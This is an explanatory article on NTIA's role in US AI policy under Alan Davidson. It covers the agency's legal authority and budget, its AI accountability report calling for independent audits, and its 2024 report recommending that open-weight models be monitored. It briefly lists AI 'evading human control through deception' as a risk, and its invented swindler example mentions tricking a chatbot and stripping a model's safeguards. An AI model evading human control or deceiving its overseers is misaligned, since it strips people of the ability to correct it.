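# Alan Davidson and NTIA's institutional role in US AI policy

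## NTIA's role as presidential adviser and Alan Davidson's appointment

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is a small agency in the US Department of Commerce. It advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies, and awards grants for building broadband networks. Its head is the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Communications and Information, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Alan Davidson, a computer scientist and lawyer, held that post from January 2022 to January 2025. Under him, NTIA wrote two federal studies of artificial intelligence, one on how to hold AI systems accountable and one on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

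NTIA cannot regulate AI companies. It has power over federal radio use and broadband money, but on most other subjects it can only study, consult and recommend. Even its standing to advise on AI is not obvious from the law, because Congress described the agency's subject differently when explaining why NTIA should exist than when listing what it does.

### From a White House office to a statute

Until the late 1970s, the President had a telecommunications adviser in the White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy. Jimmy Carter abolished that office through Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1977, published that October (Federal Register, 1977), which also created the post of Assistant Secretary at Commerce. In March 1978, *Executive Order 12046* (Carter, 1978) moved most of the office's functions to the Secretary of Commerce. Section 2-401, reproduced by the National Security Archive, made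 the Secretary the President's principal adviser on telecommunications policies. In May 1978, the Secretary issued a departmental order that set up NTIA and delegated the advisory role to the Assistant Secretary.

For fourteen years, NTIA operated under an executive order and an internal Commerce Department document, either of which a later President or Secretary could have rewritten. In 1991 the House Energy and Commerce Committee warned that the agency was "vulnerable to attempts by the Department of Commerce to change its responsibilities" (quoted in Zhu 2022, *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, a Congressional Research Service report). In October 1992 Congress passed the NTIA Organization Act, which put the agency, its head and its functions into law. Congress took nearly all of the functions from Carter's reorganization, so the list reflects communications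 as they were in 1978.

### Which words can cover AI

In section 901 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, which contains the findings with which Congress justified the 1992 act, finding (b)(6) describes NTIA as the agency "principally responsible for advising the President on telecommunications and information policies". Congress assigned NTIA's actual functions in section 902. Clause (b)(2)(D) of that section omits the word "information" and makes NTIA the principal adviser on "telecommunications policies" that bear on the nation's economic and technological advancement and on regulation of the telecommunications industry.

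A lawyer who wanted to keep NTIA out of AI would start from that gap. Findings help a court to interpret a statute, but they do not normally hand out powers, and assigned functions do. The finding also refers back to the functions in Carter's order, whose own adviser clause covers telecommunications only. And "telecommunications" is a narrow word: Zhu points to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines it as the transmission of information. A program that screens job applicants does something else. (That definition belongs to a different chapter of the Code, and Congress never defined the word for NTIA's own chapter.)

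There is a decent reply that does not depend on the finding. Under section 902(b)(1), the Secretary must assign NTIA the department's "communications and information functions", and the list that follows is expressly open-ended. One item on it, (b)(2)(M), authorizes NTIA to study and make recommendations on the "convergence of computer and communications technology". An AI service that people reach over the internet fits those words fairly easily, and better than a model running offline on a laptop does.

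The broadest language is in the department's order on the Assistant Secretary, issued a month before the statute. Paragraph 6(k) of the Department of Commerce's *Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information* (1992) repeats the convergence clause but also lets the Assistant Secretary develop and recommend policies, as well as conduct studies, and adds the economic and social effects of a "greater ability to originate, manipulate and move information" to the subject. That phrase is a fair description of generative AI. But a Secretary can amend a departmental order at will, and the order cannot give NTIA any authority that the Secretary lacks. Its adviser clause, 6(a), is also limited to telecommunications.

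NTIA uses the wider wording in its undated online profile, *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, which describes it as the President's principal adviser on "telecommunications and information policy issues". Davidson (2022), in *Written Statement of Alan Davidson*, told a Senate subcommittee that NTIA had this double role "by law". His description matches the finding but is broader than the adviser clause. The difference probably mattered little for the two AI studies, because the convergence clause authorizes studies directly and hardly anyone would have grounds to challenge a nonbinding report in court. The wording would matter a great deal if NTIA tried to issue rules for AI developers, but a right to advise the President would not support such rules on either reading.

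### Powers over radio and money, advice on the rest

NTIA's strongest power is over federal transmitters. A federal agency that wants to operate a radar or a radio network must first get a frequency from NTIA, which can later change or revoke the assignment. The agency can appeal only to the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office. NTIA says in its online profile that it handles 8,000 to 10,000 frequency actions a month from 56 agencies. Private users such as broadcasters and phone companies instead get their licenses from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator that can write rules for private companies, investigate them and take enforcement action.

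NTIA's second power dates from 2021, when Congress gave it $48.2 billion to distribute for broadband in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. The largest share, $42.45 billion, went to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to get networks built. States must accept a grant's conditions to receive the money, although awarding grants is not regulation. A disputed AI condition on BEAD money later became NTIA's main part in AI policy. According to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), NTIA was preparing in September 2026 to take applications for unused BEAD funds.

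All of NTIA's work on AI under Davidson came from its advisory role. The agency can conduct studies and publish requests for comment, which are lists of questions that anyone may answer but no company has to. It also presents the administration's position to the FCC and, together with the budget office, to Congress. Section 902 does not give it the power to license AI models or to inspect or fine developers. The departmental order lets the Assistant Secretary issue regulations, but only those "necessary to carry out the functions delegated by this Order", and none of those functions extends to AI companies.

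Three other Commerce bodies work on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, tests advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, which can bind private AI and chip companies.

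### Staff and budget

NTIA asked Congress for $47 million and 125 positions for fiscal 2026, including $1 million and one position for buildings and grounds. NTIA's *FY 2026 Budget as Presented to Congress* (2025) divides the rest among five activities, nearly all of them smaller than in 2024, Davidson's last full year.

| Activity | Positions, 2024 | Budget, 2024 | Positions requested, 2026 | Budget requested, 2026 |
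| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic and international policy | 49 | $14.6 million | 31 | $10.2 million |
| Spectrum management | 30 | $8.0 million | 24 | $7.3 million |
| Communications research | 37 | $12.9 million | 29 | $11.6 million |
| Broadband programs | 43 | $18.5 million | 32 | $13.7 million |
| Public safety communications | 8 | $3.1 million | 8 | $3.1 million |
| Total | 167 | $57.0 million | 124 | $46.0 million |

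AI is in the first row, which would lose more than a third of its positions, the largest proportional cut. Those 31 people would also cover the internet's domain name system, cybersecurity, telecommunications standards, trade negotiations and children's safety online. These are requested figures, and Congress often appropriates something different.

BEAD alone is about 900 times the size of the whole 2026 request, though BEAD is a one-time sum that NTIA pays out over many years and the request covers a single year. The difference still suggests where the agency's leaders, and the senators who question them, were likely to focus. Regulators also have much larger operating budgets. In fiscal 2022, when Davidson took over, NTIA had $50 million for salaries and expenses and the FCC had $382 million.

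### The attempt to widen the power to study

Congress has not reauthorized NTIA since 1992. The statute still contains its original spending authorization, $17.6 million for fiscal 1992 and $17.9 million for 1993, and annual appropriations have funded the agency since then. In 2023 Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led H.R. 4510, a bill to update the law.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 48 to 0, according to its *Roll Call Vote # 3* (2023). Two weeks earlier, a subcommittee had approved it together with a separate AI Accountability Act. Communications Daily's *House Panel Clears NTIA Reauthorization, Spectrum Fund Bills* (2023) describes the second bill as directing NTIA to study accountability measures for AI systems used by communications networks. By limiting the study to these networks, the sponsors kept NTIA's AI assignment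 within its traditional subject.

H.R. 4510 had no such limit. The House took it up on May 14, 2024, and the full text is in the Congressional Record's *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2024). A new clause (V) would have let NTIA study, report on and make recommendations about what governments at every level and private companies were doing in communications, information or the digital economy. NTIA would no longer have needed to rely on the convergence language. On any ordinary reading, the new clause would have covered a state's AI law or a company's rules for releasing a model, though NTIA could still only have written about them. The bill would also have raised the agency's head to Under Secretary, authorized $57 million a year and established the policy office in statute. Oddly, it left the adviser clause unchanged, still without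 the word "information".

Lori Trahan, who managed the debate for the Democrats, named artificial intelligence as one of the areas where NTIA needed up-to-date authority. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, objected that the bill would blur the line between NTIA and NIST. She described NIST as an unbiased arbiter of measurements and standards, and said NTIA had "regulatory responsibilities". That phrase overstates NTIA's reach, since its regulatory work concerns government radio use. Her examples came from cybersecurity and spectrum rather than AI, but the overlap she identified was real, because an agency free to study any private practice in the digital economy would often study things that NIST was measuring.

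The House passed the bill by 374 to 36, according to Fierce Network's *House votes to modernize NTIA's role after 30 years*. The Senate received it on May 16, 2024, sent it to the Commerce Committee and never voted on it; LegiScan's *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as dead.

Latta and Matsui tried again with a much thinner bill, H.R. 2482, which the House passed on April 28, 2025. The text in the Congressional Record's *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025) has neither clause (V) nor the section on the policy office. It keeps only the phrase "publish reports" from the wider power to study. The bill would add that phrase to the convergence clause, though NTIA already publishes reports. Matsui nonetheless told the House that NTIA "advises on the rapid deployment of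 artificial intelligence". In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *NTIA Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025).

### Davidson's career and confirmation

Davidson studied mathematics and computer science at MIT, took a master's degree there in technology and policy, and later went to Yale Law School. He was an internet policy advocate at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit. At Google, he ran public policy in Washington until 2012 and defended the company's handling of mobile privacy before a Senate subcommittee. In 2015 he joined the Obama administration's Commerce Department as its first director of digital economy, a job meant to make the department's positions on internet questions more unified, so he knew how Commerce divides a technology issue among its bureaus.

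He then went to Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. As vice president of global policy, trust and security, he led teams that NTIA (2022), announcing his arrival, described as "promoting an open Internet and a healthy web". He had therefore worked for openness professionally, and Eggerton, in *Senate Approves Alan Davidson to Head NTIA*, called him an "open internet advocate". But he had also spent years at Google, so his later position on open-weight models can't be inferred from his résumé alone.

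At his confirmation hearing on December 1, 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, Davidson gave senators three priorities. *Testimony of Alan Davidson* (Davidson, 2021) lists them in order: closing the gap in broadband access, access to spectrum, and "building a better Internet", which included cybersecurity, privacy and free communication. He did not bring up AI, which would later fit most naturally under the third priority. He also described questions he had carried since his student days, including whether computers and networks would concentrate power or spread opportunity. His stated principle that "technology must serve human progress" is general enough to support almost any policy, though it suggests he expected government to take an interest in how technology turned out.

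The Senate debate over Davidson's nomination was about broadband money. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, argued for him by pointing to the $48.2 billion that NTIA had to distribute, according to the committee's *Cantwell Applauds Senate Confirmation of Davidson to Lead Broadband Infrastructure Deployment*. The Senate confirmed him 60 to 31 on January 11, 2022. Most Republicans voted no, although none spoke against him on the floor and Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, voted yes. NTIA had gone without a Senate-confirmed head since mid-2019, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Confirms Davidson as National Telecommunications and Information Administration Chief* (2022). Davidson took the oath on January 14, 2022, and left on January 20, 2025, when the Biden administration ended. Arielle Roth succeeded him.

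## The AI accountability inquiry, 2022 to 2024

By about September 2022, eight months into the job, Davidson had NTIA studying how to hold AI systems accountable. He had not raised AI at his confirmation hearing, and neither Congress nor the White House had asked for the study. The start date is based on his own recollection in State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with Alan Davidson* (2024), recorded that February, where he said the project had begun about 18 months earlier, "before large language models were cool". NTIA therefore started a few months before the public excitement that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but published its first document afterward.

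### The request for comment

Davidson opened the public part of the inquiry at the University of Pittsburgh on April 11, 2023. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) contained 34 questions, with public responses due by June 10. NTIA based its authority for the inquiry on the broader description of its advisory role and on its earlier policy work in areas such as privacy and software transparency.

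NTIA asked about topics ranging from the purpose of AI audits to what government should require. It also asked whether accountability practices could achieve much without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, and whether they might even hinder the development of trustworthy AI. It warned that too narrow an audit could create a "false sense" of assurance, and it expected methods of checking AI to stay varied for some time because AI has so many uses.

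NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), the study that came out of the inquiry, attributes about 1,250 of them to individuals and 175 to organizations. An NTIA employee read every comment.

The organizations disagreed mainly about whether accountability measures should be mandatory. GovAI, a research group, wanted the law to require outside audits of foundation models (large general-purpose models) before and after release. Anthropic and others recommended mandatory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments were enough for matters such as testing before release, and the trade group TechNet called mandatory outside audits premature.

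### From disclosure to consequences

NTIA published the report on March 27, 2024. Its principal author, Ellen P. Goodman, had spoken at the Pittsburgh launch as NTIA's senior adviser for algorithmic justice, according to Pitt Cyber's *AI Accountability Policies*.

NTIA's AI Accountability Policy Report describes accountability as a chain. Companies provide information about a system through documentation, disclosures and access to the system itself. Independent evaluators use that information to test it, and regulators, courts or customers then impose consequences. If a company claims its hiring software treats disabled applicants fairly, for example, an auditor can hardly check the claim without knowing how the software scores people, and a damning audit changes little if nobody acts on it.

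The request for comment had also used "audit" for some internal reviews, but Goodman kept the word for independent evaluations. At a minimum, she wanted an audit to test a company's claims about a system's performance, its fitness for purpose and the company's own controls. She also wanted auditors to apply criteria that the company had not chosen, on matters such as data quality and harm prevention.

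The table lists her eight recommendations. She mostly addressed them to "federal agencies" in general, so some entries in the last column are inferences from the powers each body holds.

| Group | Recommendation | Who would have to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | 1. Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors | NIST and other agencies, with outside experts |
| Guidance | 2. Standardize disclosures, for example through "nutrition labels" for AI | NIST to lead; developers to publish the information |
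| Guidance | 3. Clarify who is liable when AI causes harm | Agencies to convene legal experts; courts, Congress and state legislatures to settle the rules |
| Support | 4. Provide test data, computing power, trained staff and a National AI Research Resource | Congress for legislation and money; agencies for hiring |
| Support | 5. Fund research on testing AI, giving researchers secure access and tracing AI-made content | NIST's AI Safety Institute and the National Science Foundation |
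| Regulatory requirements | 6. Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems, as needed | Regulators of each sector; Congress where they lack the power |
| Regulatory requirements | 7. Build capacity that spans sectors, including registries of high-risk uses, incidents and audits | An existing agency or a new body; Congress to fund it |
| Regulatory requirements | 8. Require government suppliers and grantees to manage AI risks soundly | The Office of Management and Budget, and agencies that buy goods or award grants |

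NTIA could carry out almost none of the recommendations itself. The eighth is a partial exception because NTIA awards broadband grants, but that recommendation covers only AI that a grantee uses in connection with the grant.

### What one audit requirement would have taken

In *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, a talk at Yale Law School on the day the report came out, Davidson (2024) said that government "ought to require independent audits of the highest-risk AI systems". His examples were systems that directly affect physical safety or health, a category that would include software that looks for tumors in medical scans. Requiring audits of that software would have needed action from at least four parts of the government.

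Auditors need a standard to measure against, so NIST would probably have to act first. It would have to specify how to count the tumors the software misses, including which patients and scanners to use, precisely enough that two auditors would get the same result. Nextgov's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems* (2024) noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order had already told the Commerce Department to produce guidance and benchmarks for auditing AI. But NIST's standards are voluntary, and a regulator would have to decide how many misses are acceptable.

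Here, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already treats some AI systems as medical devices. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most of those in the highest class need its approval before they go on sale. A compulsory audit by a private firm would be in addition to the FDA's own review. To require one, the agency would have to establish that existing law allowed it to do so, decide which devices needed an audit, and write the rule. Hiring software would need a separate effort by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under different laws.

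The Office of Management and Budget reviews major draft rules from agencies like the FDA, so it could delay or reshape the requirement. The office also sets terms for the AI that federal agencies buy and use. If it insisted on audited software for veterans' hospitals, suppliers would have a reason to hire auditors well before any general rule took effect.

Congress would have to provide the money and any powers the FDA lacked. It would probably also have to create a body to supervise the auditors, an idea Goodman drew from the comments.

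She conceded that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible because there were too few auditors and standards, and she suggested that the requirement might need to be delayed. But she also expected a requirement to make the auditing profession grow faster. Setting a requirement that takes effect later is reasonable, provided the delay is long enough for auditors and standards to develop. Davidson told reporters that a working system could take years to build, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*.

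### Davidson's case for audits

Davidson grew more supportive of mandatory requirements as the inquiry went on. At the Pittsburgh launch, he said only that policy "may be necessary for AI", as it had been in finance (Davidson, 2023, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*). In January 2024, according to Nextgov, he said that "maybe" there would be things to mandate. Two months later, at Yale, he called for mandatory audits of the riskiest systems.

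Davidson argued from harms that were already happening. In Pittsburgh, he cited mortgage algorithms whose hidden biases had raised denial rates for communities of color, hiring tools that violated disability law, and deepfakes. At Yale, he listed risks to safety, privacy and jobs, among others, and said, "These are not hypothetical, long-term risks". This emphasis was practical because regulators already enforced lending and employment laws and could apply them to AI without waiting for Congress, but it was less helpful for harms that no one had yet seen. Goodman was more open to addressing those harms, and named dangerous capabilities in foundation models as one possible subject for audits.

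Davidson told the State of the Net audience that the country would "almost certainly in the long run, need legislation". He was cautiously optimistic that Congress would act, because AI had caught the public's imagination and members were engaging with it more than with most technology issues. But he acknowledged that 20 years of debate had produced no comprehensive national privacy law. He did not think everything had to wait for legislation. He told reporters that the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and other regulators could build audits into work they were already doing, according to Roll Call.

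### How far the comparison with finance holds

In all three speeches, Davidson compared AI audits with financial ones. He told the State of the Net audience that people can tell whether a company has really met its financial targets because accounting has accepted rules and auditors who know how to apply them. He wanted the same for AI, including "an army of auditors".

Financial auditing relies on accounting standards, legal requirements and oversight of auditors. As Goodman explained, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission recognizes them as authoritative. Securities law requires public companies to report their finances and have them audited. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, registers the audit firms, inspects them and can punish them.

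AI had no equivalent system in 2024. There were no settled standards and no general legal duty to undergo an audit, and standards bodies were only starting to work out how to certify auditors. Finance also developed its system slowly, over about 70 years. The accounting firm PwC, in a comment that Goodman quoted, called financial reporting "a child of crisis." The 1929 crash led to the first requirements, and the collapse of companies such as Enron in the early 2000s led to more.

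Some of the difference may be permanent. Accountants can express most of what they check in dollars, but fairness, safety and privacy have no common unit. NTIA had itself acknowledged that for some features of trustworthy AI, agreed standards might be "difficult or impossible to create". A developer can also change a system after the audit, or prepare it for the test. Rai, in *Biden administration official talks AI accountability procedures at Pitt panel*, reported a warning at the Pittsburgh launch from Deborah Raji, an AI auditing researcher, that hiring algorithms could hide discriminatory elements and falsely pass an audit. (Companies deceive financial auditors too, of course, which is one reason for the oversight board.)

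In 2024, AI auditing was probably closer to the auditing of companies' environmental and social records, where standards vary widely, than to financial auditing. Goodman quoted a warning that certificates from such audits can become "cheap talk", but she also found that practice had become more uniform as governments demanded better reporting. So the comparison with finance is a good description of where AI auditing might end up, which is mostly how Davidson used it, but weak evidence that audits would have worked well in 2024.

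### Objections to the report

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the report relied too heavily on regulation. In a statement published in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she said policy should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers instead of diverting the money to "hiring more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster.

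Goodman had already addressed much of this. The US Chamber of Commerce had estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while other commenters considered audits cheap compared with developing a system. She suggested lowering the cost by sharing standards and building on companies' internal checks. She argued against relying on voluntary measures because companies may go easy on themselves when they do their own evaluations, and because several commenters doubted that the market would reward rigorous outside audits.

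Omaar has a point about flexibility, especially while standards are unsettled, because a bad test is harder to drop once it is in law. The cost would also be a much heavier burden for a small maker of medical software than for a leading AI lab. But under a voluntary framework, the company still decides whether anyone outside checks its claims, which was the problem NTIA had set out to solve.

The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, by contrast, distrusted any regime that relied on voluntary compliance or "outsources key aspects of the process to industry". Goodman quoted them in support of compulsory evaluations, but their objection also counts against private audits, at least where the audited company picks and pays the auditor. She wanted auditors to meet standards of independence and disclose their methods, and insisted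 that audits could not replace inspection by regulators. Those safeguards answer part of the objection, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors do.

### Uptake through 2026

Federal action on the recommendations is hard to credit to NTIA, because much of it was under way before the report appeared. The executive order had already called for auditing guidance, and NIST had set up the AI Safety Institute the month before. The Office of Management and Budget finished its guidance on agencies' use of AI a day after NTIA published the report, too soon for it to have shaped the guidance much.

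Congress did not grant the missing powers. Roll Call described two Senate proposals pending in March 2024. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted a new oversight agency with authority to audit AI companies and license some of them. A group led by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar proposed an expert body to advise the Commerce Department on standards. Neither proposal became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

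The states went further. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It was the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York City already required bias audits of some hiring tools when NTIA began taking comments. The Illinois audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

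Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws on advanced AI but no audit requirement. The version that New York's governor first signed required annual outside audits, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, but the amended law does not. Illinois, California and New York all require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which partly matches NTIA's recommendations on disclosure and incident registries.

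The Illinois audit has several features Goodman had wanted, including a legal duty that takes effect after a delay. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the signed one bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but payment cannot depend on a favorable result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish the findings, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

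Its coverage is quite different from what Davidson had in mind. In the same version, the duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would not cover a small company's tumor-detection software or a biased mortgage algorithm.

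Illinois also largely failed to fill the gap in standards. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, but auditors of advanced AI have only begun to develop such standards. Companies write the safety frameworks themselves, so the audits will check whether they follow what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls "their own standards". That is closer to verifying a company's claims than to the wider audit that Goodman recommended.

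This may help explain why large developers could accept the bill. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, the Daily Herald reported, although OpenAI had told NTIA in 2023 that voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before release.

Any influence NTIA had on the Illinois law was probably indirect. Lawmakers based the bill on those in California and New York, according to Dougherty (2026). The earlier version of the act would let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal audit requirement. NTIA had recommended roughly that kind of requirement in 2024, but Congress had not enacted it.

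## The report on open-weight models, 2023 to 2024

NTIA chose to do the accountability study, but President Biden ordered the next one. Section 4.6 of his 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to report to him on powerful models whose weights are widely available. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The order told the Secretary to work through the Assistant Secretary, consult the public and the Secretary of State, and recommend policies. Because a President can ask anyone for advice, the order settled whether NTIA had a proper role in advising on AI, though only for this subject.

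The order did not cover every downloadable model. To count as a "dual-use foundation model", a system had to learn from broad data, generally without human labels, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples:

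- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control through deception

Built-in safeguards did not exempt a model, which makes sense for open weights because users can strip the safeguards out.

The size threshold was a poor fit from the start. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), its response to the order, set the threshold at 10 billion parameters and then listed problems with it. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, beat the company's older 70-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks. The definition also left out open-weight models far below the threshold that people were already using to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

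### Davidson's two fears

Davidson opened the public consultation on December 13, 2023, at the Center for Democracy and Technology. When an interviewer at State of the Net later asked him about the lobbying power of the largest technology companies, he said NTIA had "very consciously" held its first session at a public interest organization.

Davidson (2023), in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, described two opposing fears. The first was about safety. He had heard a prominent venture capitalist argue that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project", which he thought was perhaps extreme, but he took the concern seriously. The second was that a handful of companies would control access to the most important models, which would harm competition and innovation. He said the debate did not need to be "either-or".

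By February 2024 Davidson was calling the study NTIA's "most interesting homework assignment" under the order. He also restated his earlier point more firmly, telling State of the Net that openness was a gradient rather than a binary choice. A developer can keep the weights private and let the public use the model through a website, give the weights to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages and check for problems at each one. It can also publish the weights but withhold the training data, or publish everything.

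This is a useful correction to how people usually argue about open models, but it has limits. Most of the choices that preserve control come before anyone can download the weights. After that, a developer can still attach a license, but NTIA conceded that licenses can be hard to enforce.

### 332 comments and a deadline

NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on February 21. NTIA asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone could regain control of weights that had already been released. Comments were due on March 27. NTIA (2024) counted 332 comments, less than a quarter of the number it had received on AI accountability.

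Two of Davidson's former employers, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, were among the advocates for openness. R Street's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* reproduces a coalition letter that had a contact at each. The letter asked that agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science have a say, not only the national security agencies. NTIA also heard the security side. On March 21, Davidson spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and asked how foreign adversaries might use open-weight models.

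The 270 days ended on July 26, 2024. NTIA sent its report to the White House that week, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, and published it on July 30.

### How marginal risk works

NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, the additional risk created by publishing a model's weights. In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, Davidson (2024) explained that this meant comparing open-weight models with the risks that already exist "from widely-available information, or from closed models".

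Suppose a swindler wants to send pensioners letters that appear to come from their bank. (The numbers here are invented.)

1. Using sample letters from a web search, he can write 10 convincing letters a day.
2. Using a closed chatbot, he can write 50. He has to trick it into helping, and the company may notice and close his account.
3. Using an open model with its safeguards removed, he can write 60, and no company is watching.

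He can write 60 letters a day with the open model, but its marginal risk is 10 letters a day, because he could have written the other 50 with the closed chatbot. If last year's open model, which thousands of people have already downloaded, can produce 55, blocking this year's model would prevent only five letters a day.

NTIA's formal test uses the same comparisons. A risk counts as marginal if it is greater for open dual-use models than for closed ones and for other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. For policies that would restrict weights, the risk must also exceed that from open models already in circulation. NTIA applied the same test to benefits. For example, a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company, an advantage that closed models accessed over the internet can't easily match.

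NTIA's test compares each new model with earlier releases but has no step for adding up small increases. If each model lets a swindler write five more letters a day, no single release looks worth blocking, yet after ten releases the swindler is writing 50 more a day. NTIA did warn that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

The method was hard to apply. NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with weapons than information already on the internet. On the same page, it called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "unclear". The second statement probably better reflects what was known in 2024. NTIA also noted that getting the materials and doing the laboratory work may be harder than learning how to make a weapon. It was also unsure about cyberattacks, and thought that phishing and similar deceptions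 might add the most risk in the near term. It could not determine whether open models as a whole carried more marginal risk than benefit.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA considered three policies.

| Policy | What it could involve | Main case for it | Main case against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict open weights | Bans on publishing some weights, licensing, export controls or mandatory staged release | Malicious users and rival states would have less to build on | Safety research would suffer, talent and investment could move abroad, and foreign models would remain available |
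| Monitor and prepare to act | Continuous testing of open and closed models, with staff and powers ready for a response | Government gains time and expertise and can aim at specific risks | It costs money, burdens companies and may not reduce the risk much |
| Accept or promote openness | Leaving the market alone, or favoring open models through subsidies and government purchasing | It imposes the least regulation and helps small firms and academics | Government would understand the dangers less well and might make them worse |

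The report recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them for the time being, because the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. This position is more modest than the press release from NTIA (2024), which carried the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" and used the phrase "embracing openness".

Because the evidence was inconclusive, NTIA also considered that a ban would itself limit further evidence, since outside researchers learn a great deal from models they can take apart. It thought restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk" because they would heavily burden people who use and build open models. The FDA does the opposite with the riskiest medical devices, requiring evidence of safety before it approves them. NTIA had a decent argument against treating weights that way,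 since nobody in 2024 had a reliable safety test for developers to pass. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code.

Davidson called the policy "monitor, but not mandate" in Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024). He compared open models with open-source software, which had turned out safer than people expected because many users could look for bugs. The analogy is weaker for weights, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code to find and fix a faulty line. Davidson did not rule out future mandates, saying, "It may ultimately be that we need to have requirements in place."

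### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

The monitoring was to run as a cycle, with agencies first collecting evidence by doing research, funding outside research and testing models, including closed ones. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits and, where the law allowed, require them, an idea from its accountability report four months earlier. For each risk, officials would keep a file listing indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses.

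They would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. If the marginal risk substantially outweighed the marginal benefit, the government could restrict access to the weights or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials.

An appendix works through one case, in which AI helps a domestic attacker make a weapon. It uses two indicators: how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. Some of the combinations come out like this:

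| Training needed | Where the materials come from | Response to consider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate | Heavily regulated supplier | None |
| Doctorate | Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Restrict the materials |
| Master's degree | Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Restrict the models or the materials |
| None beyond an average adult's | Heavily regulated supplier | Restrict the models |

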